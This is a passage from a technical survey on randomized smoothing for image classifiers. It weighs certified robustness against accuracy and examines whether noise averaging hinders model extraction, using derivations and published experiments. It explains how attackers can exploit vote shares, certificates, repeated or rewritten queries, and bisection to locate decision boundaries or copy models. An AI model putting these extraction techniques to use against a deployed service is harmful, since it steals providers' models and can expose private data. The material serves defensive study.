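Using fewer copies leads to more abstentions. With σ = 0.25, the smoothed model abstained on 12% of ImageNet pictures at 100 copies and on 1% at 10,000. Accuracy was 65% and 69% respectively. The difference is fairly small because most of the abstentions at 100 copies were on pictures the model would have misclassified. Paying customers might still object to getting no answer to 12% of their queries.

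More noise allows larger certified radii but makes the model less accurate. The table shows Cohen and colleagues' results on ImageNet. Each of the last four columns gives the share of pictures that the model labelled correctly and certified at that column's radius.

| σ | Accuracy | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 2.0 | Radius 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 49% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 46% | 37% | 0% | 0% |
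| 1.00 | 44% | 38% | 33% | 19% | 12% |

The zeros come from the limited number of samples. With 100,000 copies, even a unanimous vote can't certify a radius above 0.95 at σ = 0.25 or 1.91 at σ = 0.5.

Region-based classification seemed to avoid this loss of accuracy, but it used much less noise. On CIFAR-10, Cao and Gong changed each pixel value by at most 0.02, a standard deviation of about 0.012. The smallest σ that Cohen and colleagues report for the same data set is 0.12, ten times as much. Their model was 83% accurate at that level and 47% accurate at σ = 1.00. The base networks and training also differed, but a provider shouldn't expect a large neighbourhood to preserve accuracy just because a very small one did.

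Part of the loss arises in training. An ordinary network has never seen images with so much noise and may label them badly, so Cohen and colleagues trained their base models on noisy images. Gao, Rosenberg and colleagues (*Analyzing Accuracy Loss in Randomized Smoothing Defenses*, 2020) proved that beyond a certain noise level, this training restricts what a model can learn. For example, if two training images of different classes are close together, heavy noise can turn both into nearly the same picture, and no model can give that picture both labels. In their experiments, smoothing was ineffective without this training, and training on noise gave some protection even without smoothing.

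Smoothing can also harm some classes much more than others. Suppose inputs lie on a line, with "dog" between −0.6 and 0.6 and "cat" everywhere else. With σ = 0.5, 77% of the noisy copies of an input at 0 are labelled "dog", and the smoothed model still labels almost all of the original interval "dog". With σ = 1, the share at 0 falls to 45%. It is even lower at every other point, so the smoothed model labels every input "cat".

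Cohen and colleagues used a base model of this shape to show that the true radius can be much larger than the certified one. In their example, the smoothed model's label never changes, however far the input moves. Such a model is perfectly stable but useless for recognising dogs. If only 1% of customers' inputs were dogs, getting every dog wrong would lower overall accuracy by just one percentage point. This kind of harm isn't visible in the ImageNet table because it averages over a thousand classes.

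### Smoothing a finished model

Many providers already have a trained model and would prefer not to train it again on noisy inputs. Lecuyer and colleagues partly solved this problem for ImageNet. They placed a small autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its own input, in front of a trained Inception model and added the noise inside the autoencoder. They still had to train Inception for another 20,000 steps.

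Salman and colleagues removed that step in 2020 with a method called denoised smoothing. The defender still adds Gaussian noise to copies of the input, but then passes each copy through a separate network trained to remove the noise. The finished classifier labels the cleaned copies without any retraining, and the defender takes a vote.

Cohen and colleagues' guarantee still holds because it applies to any base model, and the base model now consists of the denoiser and the classifier. The radius depends on how well the denoiser works. If it blurs away the markings that distinguish two species of bird, the votes will split and the radius will be small, even if the classifier is excellent on clean photographs. The defender also has to run a second network on every copy.

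### Certificates for top-K answers

The standard certificate covers only the top label. In 2020, Jia and colleagues extended it to top-K predictions by giving a radius within which a given class is certain to stay among the K most likely. A provider that returns the K labels with the most votes, without their scores, combines truncation and averaging.

Suppose six classes, A to F, receive vote shares of 0.50, 0.02, 0.30, 0.02, 0.15 and 0.01, the same numbers as the scores in the earlier truncation example. The standard certificate at σ = 0.5 compares A with C, the class with the second-largest share, and gives a radius of 0.25 × (Φ⁻¹(0.50) − Φ⁻¹(0.30)) ≈ 0.13.

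To push A out of the top two, an attacker has to move two other classes above it. C is already close, but the attacker must also move E or a smaller class above A, so the radius depends on the gap between A and E and is 0.25 × (Φ⁻¹(0.50) − Φ⁻¹(0.15)) ≈ 0.26. The same reasoning gives the other values in the table.

| Class | Share of the vote | Stays first | Stays in top 2 | Stays in top 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
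| A | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.51 |
| C | 0.30 | – | 0.13 | 0.38 |
| E | 0.15 | – | – | 0.25 |

These values are safe but not always the largest possible. A tighter calculation is possible when several rivals have similar shares, because they can't all gain the same votes.

A larger K gives honest users a more stable list, because an attacker has to make a larger change to remove the correct class from it. But each extra label also gives an extractor more information. The certificate covers only whether a class is on the list, so its position may still change.

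### Beyond images

*Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) extends smoothing from Gaussian noise to other kinds of random change, each with its own guarantee. Adding 0.3 to a word is meaningless, but a defender could delete or replace random words in a prompt. Voting is harder to adapt to generated text, because a hundred noisy prompts may produce a hundred differently worded answers with no obvious average or majority. The method therefore suits a model that returns one of a few labels better than it suits a chatbot.

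Researchers have also applied averaging to numerical predictions as well as labels. *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction* (Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues, 2026) studies models that predict where nearby vehicles will go. The attacker drives in a slightly unusual way to mislead the prediction. The defence makes 20 noisy copies of the vehicle's recorded path and averages the 20 resulting predictions.

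The results varied widely between models and types of noise. For one model, tested on data from German roundabouts, an attack that moved the path by up to 0.25 metres raised the average error from 0.12 to 4.99 metres. The best version of smoothing reduced the error under attack to 0.49 metres but roughly tripled the error without an attack, to 0.38 metres. Smoothing with another type of noise doubled the error under attack compared with no defence. For another model, tested on data from a driving simulator, smoothing halved the error under the strongest attack and left the error without an attack unchanged.

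Schumann and colleagues conclude in their abstract that smoothing improves robustness without reducing ordinary accuracy. Their roundabout results contradict this for the first model, as they acknowledge later in the paper. The study covers only two models and provides little evidence about smoothing in general, but it shows that stability and ordinary accuracy still conflict in at least some recent uses.

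### Stable labels can still be copied

A certificate guarantees that small changes to an input won't change its label, but it doesn't limit how much an extractor can learn from that label. A model with excellent certificates can therefore still be very easy to copy.

The clearest example is a two-class linear classifier, such as the logistic regression models that Tramèr and colleagues copied. Cohen and colleagues prove that smoothing never changes its labels, however large σ is, because more than half of a Gaussian cloud always lies on the same side of a flat boundary as its centre. The certified radius equals the exact distance to the boundary, the largest radius that any certificate could guarantee. But an extractor who sees only labels can still find the boundary by bisection. The only difference is that the provider needs many more noisy copies of an input to settle the vote when the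 input is very close to the boundary.

Some work on smoothing uses extraction as a tool. In *Privacy-preserving Universal Adversarial Defense for Black-box Models*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2024) wanted to protect a model whose owner wouldn't share its parameters. They queried the model, trained a copy to match its logits, and then smoothed the copy. The model they queried wasn't smoothed, so their results don't show whether smoothing would have made it harder to copy.

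## What does a neighbourhood average hide from an extractor, and what does it reveal?

A provider that runs its model on many noisy copies of an input can return the mean scores, each class's share of the vote, or just the winning label. The provider does the same work in each case, but an extractor learns very different amounts. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) distinguishes a soft smoothed classifier, which returns the averages, from a hard one, which returns only the class with the highest average.

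### Fine detail and broad shape

Averaging over Gaussian noise replaces each output of the base model with a weighted mean of the outputs at surrounding inputs, with closer inputs weighted more heavily. This is a convolution, and *Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing* (2020) defines the smoothed model as the base model convolved with the noise. *DAVE* (2026) applies the same operation to maps of the image regions behind a model's decision and calls it low-pass filtering, which preserves slow variation and suppresses fast variation.

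A single ripple shows how strong the filter is. The calculation is a derivation from the definition of the average, not a published result about extraction. Suppose that a score varies as sin(ωx) along some direction, so that its wavelength is 2π/ω. Adding noise δ to the input gives

sin(ωx + ωδ) = sin(ωx) · cos(ωδ) + cos(ωx) · sin(ωδ).

Positive and negative noise are equally likely, so the second term averages to zero. For Gaussian noise, the mean of cos(ωδ) is exp(−σ²ω²/2), and the averaged score is therefore

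exp(−σ²ω²/2) · sin(ωx).

The ripple keeps its position and wavelength but loses height. The table shows how much of the height survives.

| Wavelength | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 0.7% | Less than 0.001% |
| 2 | 73% | 29% | 0.7% |
| 5 | 95% | 82% | 45% |
| 10 | 99% | 95% | 82% |

A wavelength of 1 is short for an image classifier. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so shifting all of them by 0.018 (less than 5 steps on the 0 to 255 scale) moves the image a distance of 1. The same visible change covers twice the distance in an image with twice the height and width. Similarly, Cohen and colleagues observed that high-resolution images stay recognisable under stronger noise. A provider therefore can't reuse a value of σ at a different image size and expect it to hide the same details.

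Class boundaries lose their fine detail in the same way. Suppose the boundary between "cat" and "dog" is a wave that deviates by up to 0.1 on either side of a straight line, with a wavelength of 1. At σ = 0.5, the smoothed model's boundary deviates by only about 0.0007. To an extractor who sees the smoothed labels, the boundary would look like a straight line with the correct position and angle.

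### One ReLU unit

Averaging also removes the kinks that parameter-recovery attacks look for. For a unit with input x, a noisy copy switches the unit on with probability Φ(x/σ), which contributes x · Φ(x/σ) to the mean. The noise itself contributes a little more, because the unit cuts off the negative draws that would have cancelled the positive ones. The result, again a derivation from the definition, is

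xΦ(x/σ) + σφ(x/σ),

where φ is the height of the standard Gaussian bell curve. The table gives the values for σ = 0.5.

| Input | ReLU | Averaged ReLU | Slope of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 0.004 | 0.02 |
| −0.5 | 0 | 0.042 | 0.16 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.199 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.542 | 0.84 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.004 | 0.98 |

The slope of the original unit jumps from 0 to 1 at a single point, while the slope of the average rises gradually as the input goes from about −1 to 1. An extractor can still locate an isolated kink by extending the straight parts on either side until they meet, but kinks that lie close together are much harder to separate. Before averaging, two units that switch on at −0.1 and 0.1 differ by up to 0.1 from two that both switch on at 0. Averaging reduces the largest difference to 0.008.

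For a network with one hidden layer, averaging the raw outputs removes the kinks but leaves the weights unchanged. The mean of a sum is the sum of the means, so averaging only replaces each ReLU with a rounded curve. An extractor who knows σ could fit a network built from these curves and try to recover the original weights. Deeper networks have no such simple formula, because the noise passes through the nonlinearities of earlier layers before it reaches later ones.

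### Rounding and sampling error do the hiding

The factor exp(−σ²ω²/2) becomes tiny for short ripples but never reaches zero. An extractor who had the exact average at every point could therefore, in principle, restore each ripple to its original height by dividing by this factor and reconstruct the base model.

This multiplication also magnifies errors. At σ = 0.5, restoring a ripple of wavelength 1 means multiplying by 139. If the ripple was originally 0.1 high, averaging leaves about 0.0007. If the provider rounds scores to two decimals, the rounding error can be as large as 0.005, which the multiplication raises to about 0.7, or about seven times the ripple's original height. For a wavelength of 0.5, the surviving fraction is about three billionths, which is too small for a 32-bit number with about seven significant digits, though a 64-bit number could still hold it.

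Sampling error has a similar effect even if the provider doesn't round its answers. If the score varies between noisy copies with a standard deviation of 0.2, the mean of 1,000 copies has a typical error of 0.006. That is about nine times the height of the damped ripple, and undoing the blur amplifies it to 0.9. An extractor can reduce the error by paying for repeated queries. The error also shrinks if the provider averages more copies to give customers more accurate answers, so a provider that wants to hide the base model's fine detail benefits from leaving its answers somewhat less precise than customers would like.

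### A vote share measures distance

Vote shares can reveal more than the base model's own label would have. Take an input at a distance t from a flat boundary. Only the part of the noise that points towards the boundary matters, so the share of noisy copies that stay on the input's side is

Φ(t/σ).

At σ = 0.5, an input at a distance of 0.3 gets a share of 0.726. An extractor who knows σ and receives this share can invert the formula to recover the distance from a single answer. When the share is estimated from 100 noisy copies, its typical error is 0.045, which makes the distance uncertain by about 0.07. With 1,000 copies, the uncertainty falls to 0.02.

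The hard label would only have shown which side of the boundary the input is on. An extractor who knew the direction of the boundary, and that it lay within a distance of 1, would need four label queries to reach about the same precision as one vote share from 100 copies. The vote share's advantage grows when the extractor doesn't know the direction. For a linear classifier, the distance is a linear function of the input, so every exact vote share gives a linear equation, just as a logistic regression score does.

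At σ = 0.5, the two-feature model with weights 2 and −1 and a constant of 0.5 gives the inputs (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) vote shares of 0.673, 0.987 and 0.327 for the positive class. Inverting the formula gives distances from the boundary of 0.224, 1.118 and −0.224, where the minus sign marks the other side. The same subtraction as before then gives weights of 0.894 and −0.447 and a constant of 0.224. These are the original numbers divided by 2.236, so they describe the same boundary.

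Vote shares hide the factor of 2.236, as hard labels do, because each noisy copy contributes only a label. They reveal where the boundary is but not how confident the base model was, whereas averaged scores depend on both.

The measurement works only near the boundary. In the example, 100 copies give the distance of 1.118 only to within about 0.17, because so few of them land on the other side. Further out, all the copies get the same label, and the extractor learns only that the boundary is some way off. Real boundaries also curve, and with several classes, two boundaries at once can lower a class's share of the vote, so the calculated distance is only an estimate.

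Vote shares also help an extractor who trains a copy instead of solving equations. A confident base model might give a photograph a score of 0.999 for "cat" and almost nothing for any other class. Over noisy copies of the photograph, the votes might split 73 to 25 to 2 between "cat", "dog" and "fox", so the extractor learns which classes the model confuses. Softened scores help distillation in a similar way.

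### Certificates, and releasing only the winner

Near a flat boundary, a certified radius reveals the distance to that boundary, as a vote share does. *Et Tu Certifications* (Cullen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) showed that this helps attackers find adversarial examples. Their attack takes steps slightly longer than the certified radius, since no shorter step can change the label. After reaching a point with a wrong label, it uses the certificate there to move back towards the original image while keeping that label.

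On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, the new attack fooled the model with a median change of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for a standard attack that ignores certificates, and took about a quarter of the time. But the attacker has to calculate how the vote shares change with the input, which requires more than query access. An extractor who only sends queries could use the radius as a distance estimate but couldn't run the attack as tested.

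Cullen and colleagues recommend that providers keep both the certificates and the vote shares secret, because anyone with the shares and σ can recalculate the certificate. In their view, only the predicted class is safe to release. They acknowledge that an attacker could still train a substitute model on the predicted labels, and they leave testing how well the remedy works to future research.

Releasing only the winning label hides how far an input lies from a decision boundary, because every input on the same side gets the same answer, whether it lies 0.1 or 1 away. *Robust Privacy* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a guarantee about individual inputs. If the label is the same everywhere within a distance R of x, someone who sees only the label can't tell x from any other input within that distance.

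One test of this idea used a model that flags high-risk patients. The attacker knows everything about a patient except age, and queries the model to find out which ages below 60 are compatible with a "high-risk" label. Without smoothing, the median range of possible ages was 23.5 years. With σ = 1 and 5,000 noisy copies, the range widened to 30.0 years, but the model's accuracy fell from 100% to 84.2%. At σ = 0.1, accuracy stayed at 99.9% and the range was 23.4 years, so smoothing gave no measurable protection. The attacker still found a boundary at every setting. Stronger smoothing seems to widen the range mainly by moving that boundary to a younger age, which also makes some labels wrong.

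The second test gives better support. It uses a face-reconstruction attack like that of Fredrikson and colleagues, except that the attacker sees only labels. Smoothing with σ = 0.05 reduced the attack's success rate from 73% to 21%, while accuracy fell only from 100% to 98.4%. Smoothing works for the same reason that rounding worked against the Fredrikson attack. Jin and colleagues used the attack's recommended settings, so it is again unclear how well an adaptive attacker would do.

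### Fresh noise or fixed noise

A provider can draw new noise for every query or reuse old noise. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, argue for reuse. They compared ordinary randomised smoothing on CIFAR-10 with a version that adds the same set of noise draws to every input. With about five or more draws, the two versions were equally robust to an attacker who followed the gradient to cause errors. The protection therefore came from combining several nearby predictions and owed little to the randomness.

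Fresh noise is worse than fixed noise against someone who repeats a query, because fixed noise gives the same answer every time. If a provider using fresh noise returns the right label 95% of the time for some input, querying that input ten times gives a 40% chance of at least one wrong label.

Drawing fresh noise for each query also lets an extractor estimate an input's distance from the boundary, even when the provider returns only labels. Suppose the true vote share for "cat" is 0.55, which at σ = 0.5 puts the input 0.06 from a flat boundary. With 101 noisy copies per query, the provider returns "cat" about 84% of the time. An extractor who sends the input repeatedly can tell from the changing label that the boundary is close, and can estimate the distance from how often each label appears.

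Using one fixed set of draws for all inputs stops the flicker but has drawbacks of its own, which follow from the formula for the average. The provider then returns

(1/n) Σᵢ f(x + δᵢ)

with the same δ₁, …, δₙ every time. If f is the raw output of a ReLU network, this average still has kinks. Each original kink appears n times, shifted by the different draws and with 1/n of the original change in slope. With 100 draws, a ripple of wavelength 1 typically keeps about 10% of its height at σ = 0.5, compared with 0.7% in the ideal average. An extractor who compares two neighbouring inputs also gets an exact difference, because both answers contain the same draws. With fresh noise, the sampling error would usually swamp such a small difference.

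As a compromise, a provider can derive the noise from the input with a secret key, so that each input always gets the same noise. Diffix, a database product, uses a similar method to protect personal records. It adds noise to the answers to counting queries, and the same query condition always gets the same noise. *Diffix-Birch* (2018), which describes the design, presents this as a defence against attackers who average repeated answers.

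Gadotti, Houssiau and colleagues (2018), in *When the Signal is in the Noise*, got around Diffix's noise by rewriting queries. Adding a condition that doesn't change the true count produces a new noise sample for the same question. With a median of 304 queries per person, they inferred private attributes with 93% to 97% accuracy on four data sets. They succeeded partly because some of Diffix's noise depends on which people the query matches, a feature that classifiers don't share.

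Rewriting is even easier with images. Changing one of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by a single step up or down gives about 6,000 near-duplicates, each with its own noise and almost exactly the same true average. If a provider derived the noise from a coarser version of the image, the near-duplicates would share the same noise, and the extractor could compare them exactly.

| Noise | Same input sent twice | Two nearly identical inputs |
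|---|---|---|
| Fresh for every query | Two independent estimates | Two independent estimates |
| One fixed set for all inputs | The same answer | Shared draws, so exact differences |
| Fixed separately for each input | The same answer | Two independent estimates |

Each choice blocks one way of using extra queries and leaves another open. Noise fixed separately for each query is probably the best of the three against a careless extractor, because repeating a query does not average the noise away and differences between neighbours stay noisy.

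### The smoothed model is the target

Averaging hides details only of the base model, which customers never see. An extractor who wants to sell the same service has to match the smoothed model, and every answer from the provider is an example of that model's behaviour. In the weaving boundary example, a copy with a straight boundary would disagree with the base model on a thin strip of inputs but agree with the service almost everywhere. If the lost detail was useful, both the copy and the provider's service are less accurate than the base model.

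Jin and colleagues make the same distinction. Their guarantee covers what a label reveals about one input, and they say explicitly that it isn't designed to prevent someone from learning the overall function from many queries. In the face experiment at σ = 0.08, going from 10 to 100 noisy copies raised accuracy from 78.3% to 81.6% and lowered the attack's success rate from 12% to 8%. But more noisy copies also give an extractor cleaner labels to train on.

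A smoother function may even be easier to learn. A rule of thumb from signal processing is that recording a ripple takes slightly more than two measurements per wavelength. Along a line of length 10, capturing ripples of wavelength 1 therefore takes just over 20 queries, but if averaging removes all wavelengths shorter than 5, just over 4 are enough. On a square grid with sides of length 10, the numbers are about 400 and 16. Image classifiers have far too many dimensions for a grid, but the comparison shows why removing fine detail might help an extractor.

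Learning theory supports this to some extent. Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues (2024), in *Smoothed Analysis for Learning Concepts with Low Intrinsic Dimension*, study a learner who receives random labelled examples and has to do nearly as well as the best classifier in some family. In general this is computationally hard, even if the family contains only flat boundaries. It becomes much easier if the learner only has to match classifiers whose performance survives small Gaussian changes to the input. For regions enclosed by k flat boundaries, with inputs of length at most 1, they prove that

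k^poly(log k / (σε))

examples are enough, where ε is the permitted extra error and "poly" stands for some fixed polynomial. The bound falls as σ rises. Their proof approximates the noisy classifier with a polynomial of low degree, which works because noise removes the sharp detail that such polynomials can't follow.

The paper doesn't discuss extraction, but its result applies to it under some conditions. If a smoothed model rarely changes its label under a little further noise, the learner has to do nearly as well as the model itself, and so has to come close to copying it. The model must also depend on only a few directions in the input and have a reasonably simple boundary, which is uncertain for an image classifier. The formula also gives no usable number of queries, because the polynomial in the exponent could be large.

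In a related argument about the provider's own training, Gao and colleagues say that heavy noise restricts what a model can learn, so finding the best of the remaining possible models takes fewer examples. The same should hold for an extractor, who also has fewer possible models to tell apart.

The nearest experimental evidence comes from adversarial training, another defence against adversarial examples, where the provider trains the model on altered images as well as ordinary ones. In *Careful What You Wish For*, Khaled, Nicolescu and Gohring de Magalhães (2022) ran the Knockoff Nets attack on one ordinary classifier of house numbers and eight adversarially trained ones, all about 96% accurate. The attack queried each classifier with unrelated photographs and received its full scores.

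| Queries | Copy of the ordinary classifier | Copies of the adversarially trained classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | 57.2% | 59.4% to 65.4% |
| 25,000 | 71.7% | 72.1% to 78.1% |
| 50,000 | 84.3% | 84.1% to 86.8% |

At the two smaller query budgets, every adversarially trained classifier was easier to copy than the ordinary one. At 50,000 queries, the difference had mostly disappeared. Two of the eight classifiers have identical figures at both smaller budgets, which looks like a transcription error, and the comparison rests on a single ordinary classifier, so the results need some caution. Adversarial training and smoothing both make a model less sensitive to small changes, but in different ways, and adversarial training didn't reduce these classifiers' accuracy the way heavy smoothing usually does. A copy of a heavily smoothed model might therefore need fewer queries but still be less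 useful.

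## Does neighbourhood averaging stop extraction in experiments?

In the few direct tests, neighbourhood averaging hardly hinders an extractor who trains a copy on labels, unless the noise is strong enough to make the provider's model worse. It works much better against an attacker who reconstructs faces by making small changes to one image and observing how the answer changes. The evidence on copying comes mainly from two papers, which both tested CIFAR-10 classifiers that return hard labels.

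### A guarantee about one answer

Jin and colleagues call their guarantee (R, α)-Robust Privacy. An input x has this guarantee if, with probability at least 1 − α, every input within distance R of x gets the same label as x. R is the certified radius, and α is the accepted risk that the certificate is wrong.

They explain what this protects with a guessing game. An attacker picks a second input x′ within distance R of x. A coin toss decides which of the two goes into the model, and the attacker sees the label and guesses the result of the toss. If both inputs have the same label, the guess is right half the time. The labels differ with probability at most α, and in that case the attacker might always be right. The chance of a correct guess is therefore at most

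(1 − α) · ½ + α = ½ + α/2.

With α = 0.01, that is 50.5%.

The proof assumes that the provider returns the smoothed model's exact label, but in practice the provider must estimate it from a limited number of noisy copies. In the earlier example with σ = 0.5 and a 90% vote for "cat", the certified radius is 0.64. At a distance of 0.6, the vote for "cat" could be as low as 53%. With 101 copies, the provider would return "cat" about 74% of the time at x′ and almost always at x. An attacker who guesses x′ after every "dog" and x after every "cat" would be right about 63% of the time. These figures are a worst-case calculation from the smoothing formula, not results from the paper. More copies reduce the problem, but at the edge of the radius the vote can still be almost tied.

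### Guessing a patient's age

In the experiment on patients' ages, which used 100,000 insurance records, the attacker tries to work out a patient's age from a "high-risk" label. The attack checks the label at ages 60 and 0, then repeatedly halves the interval until it has found, to within 0.01 years, the age at which the label changes. This takes about 13 more queries. The measured range runs from that age to 60.

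| σ | Noisy copies | Accuracy | Median range of possible ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| No smoothing | – | 100% | 23.50 years |
| 0.1 | 5,000 | 99.86% | 23.42 years |
| 0.6 | 1,000 | 91.15% | 26.70 years |
| 0.6 | 5,000 | 92.86% | 27.73 years |
| 1.0 | 1,000 | 81.95% | 28.37 years |
| 1.0 | 5,000 | 84.21% | 29.96 years |

The best protection adds about six and a half years to the range and lowers accuracy by almost 16 points. For a given σ, more copies improve both accuracy and privacy, so a provider can gain some protection by using more computing power.

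The certificates make the protection look stronger than it is. A radius of R guarantees that the possible ages extend at least R years on either side of the true age, within the limits of the search. With 5,000 copies, the median R grew from 4.97 years at σ = 0.1 to 14.06 at σ = 1.0, so the guaranteed range grew from about 10 years to 28. But the unprotected model already left a range of 23.5 years, more than twice what the certificate guaranteed at σ = 0.1. Jin and colleagues point out that the measured range leaves out ages above 60 and so understates the growth. Even so, a larger certified radius doesn't by itself show that smoothing has hidden more.

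The search for the patient's age is the same bisection that an extractor uses to find a class boundary. Smoothing couldn't stop the search because its first steps reach well beyond the certified radius.

### Reconstructing a face

The face-reconstruction attack by Kahla and colleagues starts with an artificial face that the model assigns to the target person. It tries slightly changed versions of the face and uses the changes in label to work out which way to move the image. The model recognised 1,000 people, and the attack targeted 100 of them. The attack succeeded on a target if a separately built network recognised that person in the final image.

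Jin and colleagues compared smoothing with two other defences, DP-SGD and randomised response. DP-SGD limits each training record's influence on each training step and adds noise to the step. Randomised response returns the model's label with a fixed probability and otherwise returns a random other label. The smoothed model took a vote over 100 noisy copies of each input and always returned a label, so abstentions couldn't make the attack fail.

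| Defence | Accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 73% |
| Smoothing, σ = 0.03 | 100% | 44% |
| Smoothing, σ = 0.05 | 98.4% | 21% |
| Smoothing, σ = 0.06 | 95.0% | 17% |
| Smoothing, σ = 0.08 | 81.6% | 8% |
| DP-SGD, least noise | 97.3% | 44% |
| DP-SGD, more noise | 61.7% | 17% |
| Randomised response, 95% of labels kept | 95.4% | 71% |

At σ = 0.1, smoothing reduced the attack's success to 4%, the lowest rate in the experiment. But accuracy had already dropped to 81.6% at σ = 0.08, so the result at σ = 0.05 matters more to a provider with paying customers. The fall from 73% to 21% is too large to be put down to chance, but with only 100 targets, the difference between 17% and 21% could easily be chance.

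Randomised response barely affected the attack, even though it made the model less accurate than smoothing did at σ = 0.05. The attack combines many probes, so a few random labels probably cancel out. Smoothing instead gives nearly all the probes the same label.

The comparison with DP-SGD is less informative. DP-SGD is meant to protect individual training records through differential privacy, which requires a small ε. In this experiment, ε was between 3.25 million and 115 million, which Jin and colleagues acknowledge provides no meaningful guarantee. They argue that stronger noise would mostly have made the model less accurate. Their results show that smoothing works better against this particular attack, but not that it better protects individual training records.

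### Copying a smoothed classifier

The third experiment tested extraction itself. DisGUIDE is an attack for extractors who have no images, and it can work from hard labels alone. It trains two copies together and generates new queries on which they disagree, because the labels for those queries should be the most useful for training. According to figures Oliynyk and colleagues collected in 2025, DisGUIDE used 8 million labels from an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier with 95.54% accuracy to reach 87.93% accuracy.

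Jin and colleagues ran DisGUIDE against a smoothed CIFAR-10 classifier, with σ between 0.01 and 0.10 and either 10 or 100 noisy copies per query. As σ increased, both the provider's model and the extractor's copy became less accurate. Using more noisy copies made the provider's model more accurate and tended to make the extractor's copy more accurate too. In the age and face experiments, using more noisy copies also improved the provider's accuracy, but it weakened the attack.

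We would expect this if the extractor is simply learning from a worse teacher. Suppose smoothing reduces the provider's accuracy from 95% to 85% and the copy's from 88% to 79%. The copy still achieves 93% of the provider's accuracy, as it did before, so a rival selling it would be in much the same competitive position. The provider could have achieved a similar effect by offering a worse model.

Jin and colleagues conclude more cautiously that the provider's model losing accuracy explains at least part of the copy's loss. They measured the copy's accuracy but not its fidelity to the smoothed model, so their results don't show how large that part is. If the copy agreed with the smoothed model as often as a copy of an undefended model agrees with its original, that would show that smoothing offers no protection beyond making the provider's model less accurate. Jin and colleagues treat extraction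 as outside the scope of their guarantee and suggest limiting the number of queries instead.

They also smoothed an already trained classifier without retraining it on noisy images. A provider that retrained would probably lose less accuracy at the same σ. If the copy's accuracy depends on the provider's, retraining would also help the extractor.

### When 99% of the labels stay the same

If a provider returns only labels, any defence that alters its answers has to change some of those labels. Oliynyk and colleagues decided that customers might accept changes to about 1% of them, and tested two defences at roughly that level. One was Cao and Gong's region-based classification, which takes a vote among random points near the input. The other was a method by Justin Grana that alters the input once, without a vote.

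The experiments used the label-only attacks described earlier against three CIFAR-10 classifiers, with up to 45,000 queries. In most cases, neither defence reduced the copy's performance by more than 1%.

That result is roughly what one would expect from the 1% limit. If 1% of 45,000 labels change, the extractor still receives 44,550 unchanged labels. Region-based classification also changes labels mainly near class boundaries, where the copy is least reliable anyway. Larger neighbourhoods would change more labels, but customers would receive those changed labels too.

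Oliynyk and colleagues conclude that no current preventive defence can protect image classifiers against extractors who use only labels. Their test is too narrow to support this, since it covered only two defences at one strength and did not include heavy smoothing. But the test does show that a provider can't expect much protection from averaging that customers would hardly notice.

### One noisy run instead of an average

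Grana (2020), in *Perturbing Inputs to Prevent Model Stealing*, tried to hide a model's parameters, not to prevent working copies. In one of his examples, a model predicts whether someone will buy a product after seeing an advertisement. An advertiser might want the parameter that measures the advertisement's effect, because it shows how much the advertisement is worth.

The simplest case is a linear model with one input, y = a + βx. Before running the model, the provider replaces x with

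x + γ(x + λε),

where ε is a fresh draw from a standard Gaussian and γ and λ are constants chosen by the provider. The answer becomes

a + (1 + γ)βx + γλβε.

The last term averages to zero over many queries, but the factor 1 + γ remains. If β = 3 and γ = 0.1, the extractor's estimate approaches 3.3 as the number of queries grows. The protection comes from stretching the input, not from the randomness. Noise centred on x, as in randomised smoothing, would leave the expected slope at 3.

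The service becomes less accurate as a result. The mean squared change in its answers is

(βγ)² · (Var(x) + λ²).

With β = 3, γ = 0.1, λ = 1 and a variance of 8.3 for x, predictions typically change by about 0.9, compared with a spread of 8.6 in the undisturbed predictions.

With several correlated inputs, the provider can make some of the errors cancel. Suppose two inputs each have a variance of 1 and a true weight of 1, and their covariance is 0.8. If the provider adds no noise, stretching both inputs by 10% changes the answer by about 0.19, while stretching one by 10% and shrinking the other by 10% changes it by only 0.06. Both of the extractor's estimates are wrong by 10% in either case.

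Logistic regression also lets the provider bias the extractor's estimate while barely changing the scores. The stretch changes the log-odds most for inputs far from zero, where the score is often already close to 0 or 1. With β = 3 and no constant, a 10% stretch raises the score for an input of 2 only from 0.9975 to 0.9986.

An adaptive extractor may be able to undo the bias. The scatter in the answers has a standard deviation of βγλ, which is 0.3 in the example with β = 3. An extractor who knows that λ = 1 can divide 0.3 by λ and subtract the result from 3.3 to get the true slope of 3. Grana therefore suggests that providers keep λ secret and vary both constants.

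Keeping λ secret doesn't stop an extractor from copying the service. The extractor's slope of 3.3 is wrong for the original model but right for the altered one, whose answers customers receive. Grana acknowledges that an extractor with enough queries could approximate the altered model, and says that the method doesn't directly address someone who only wants the model's predictive power. Oliynyk and colleagues therefore tested the method on something it wasn't designed to do, so its weak result is unsurprising. Grana's own results are mathematical and simulated, with no real data set.

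### MeCo and the importance of the attack

In 2023, Wang, Shen and colleagues proposed MeCo, a defence against extractors who have no images and generate their own. It randomises each input before the model processes it, which requires the provider to retrain the model. Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *D-ADD*, tested MeCo against two such attacks as a comparison for their own defence.

DFME receives the provider's full scores. It searches for images on which the copy and the original disagree by making small changes to an image and measuring how the original's scores change. DFMS, the hard-label attack by Sanyal and colleagues, needs only a label from the provider for each image. The table gives the accuracy of the copies.

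| Data set | Original | DFME, no defence | DFME, MeCo | DFMS, no defence | DFMS, MeCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.25% | 98.85% | 79.98% | 97.95% | 98.39% |
| FashionMNIST | 90.51% | 87.51% | 70.20% | 73.78% | 74.51% |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.27% | 91.12% | 77.25% | 89.01% | 80.51% |
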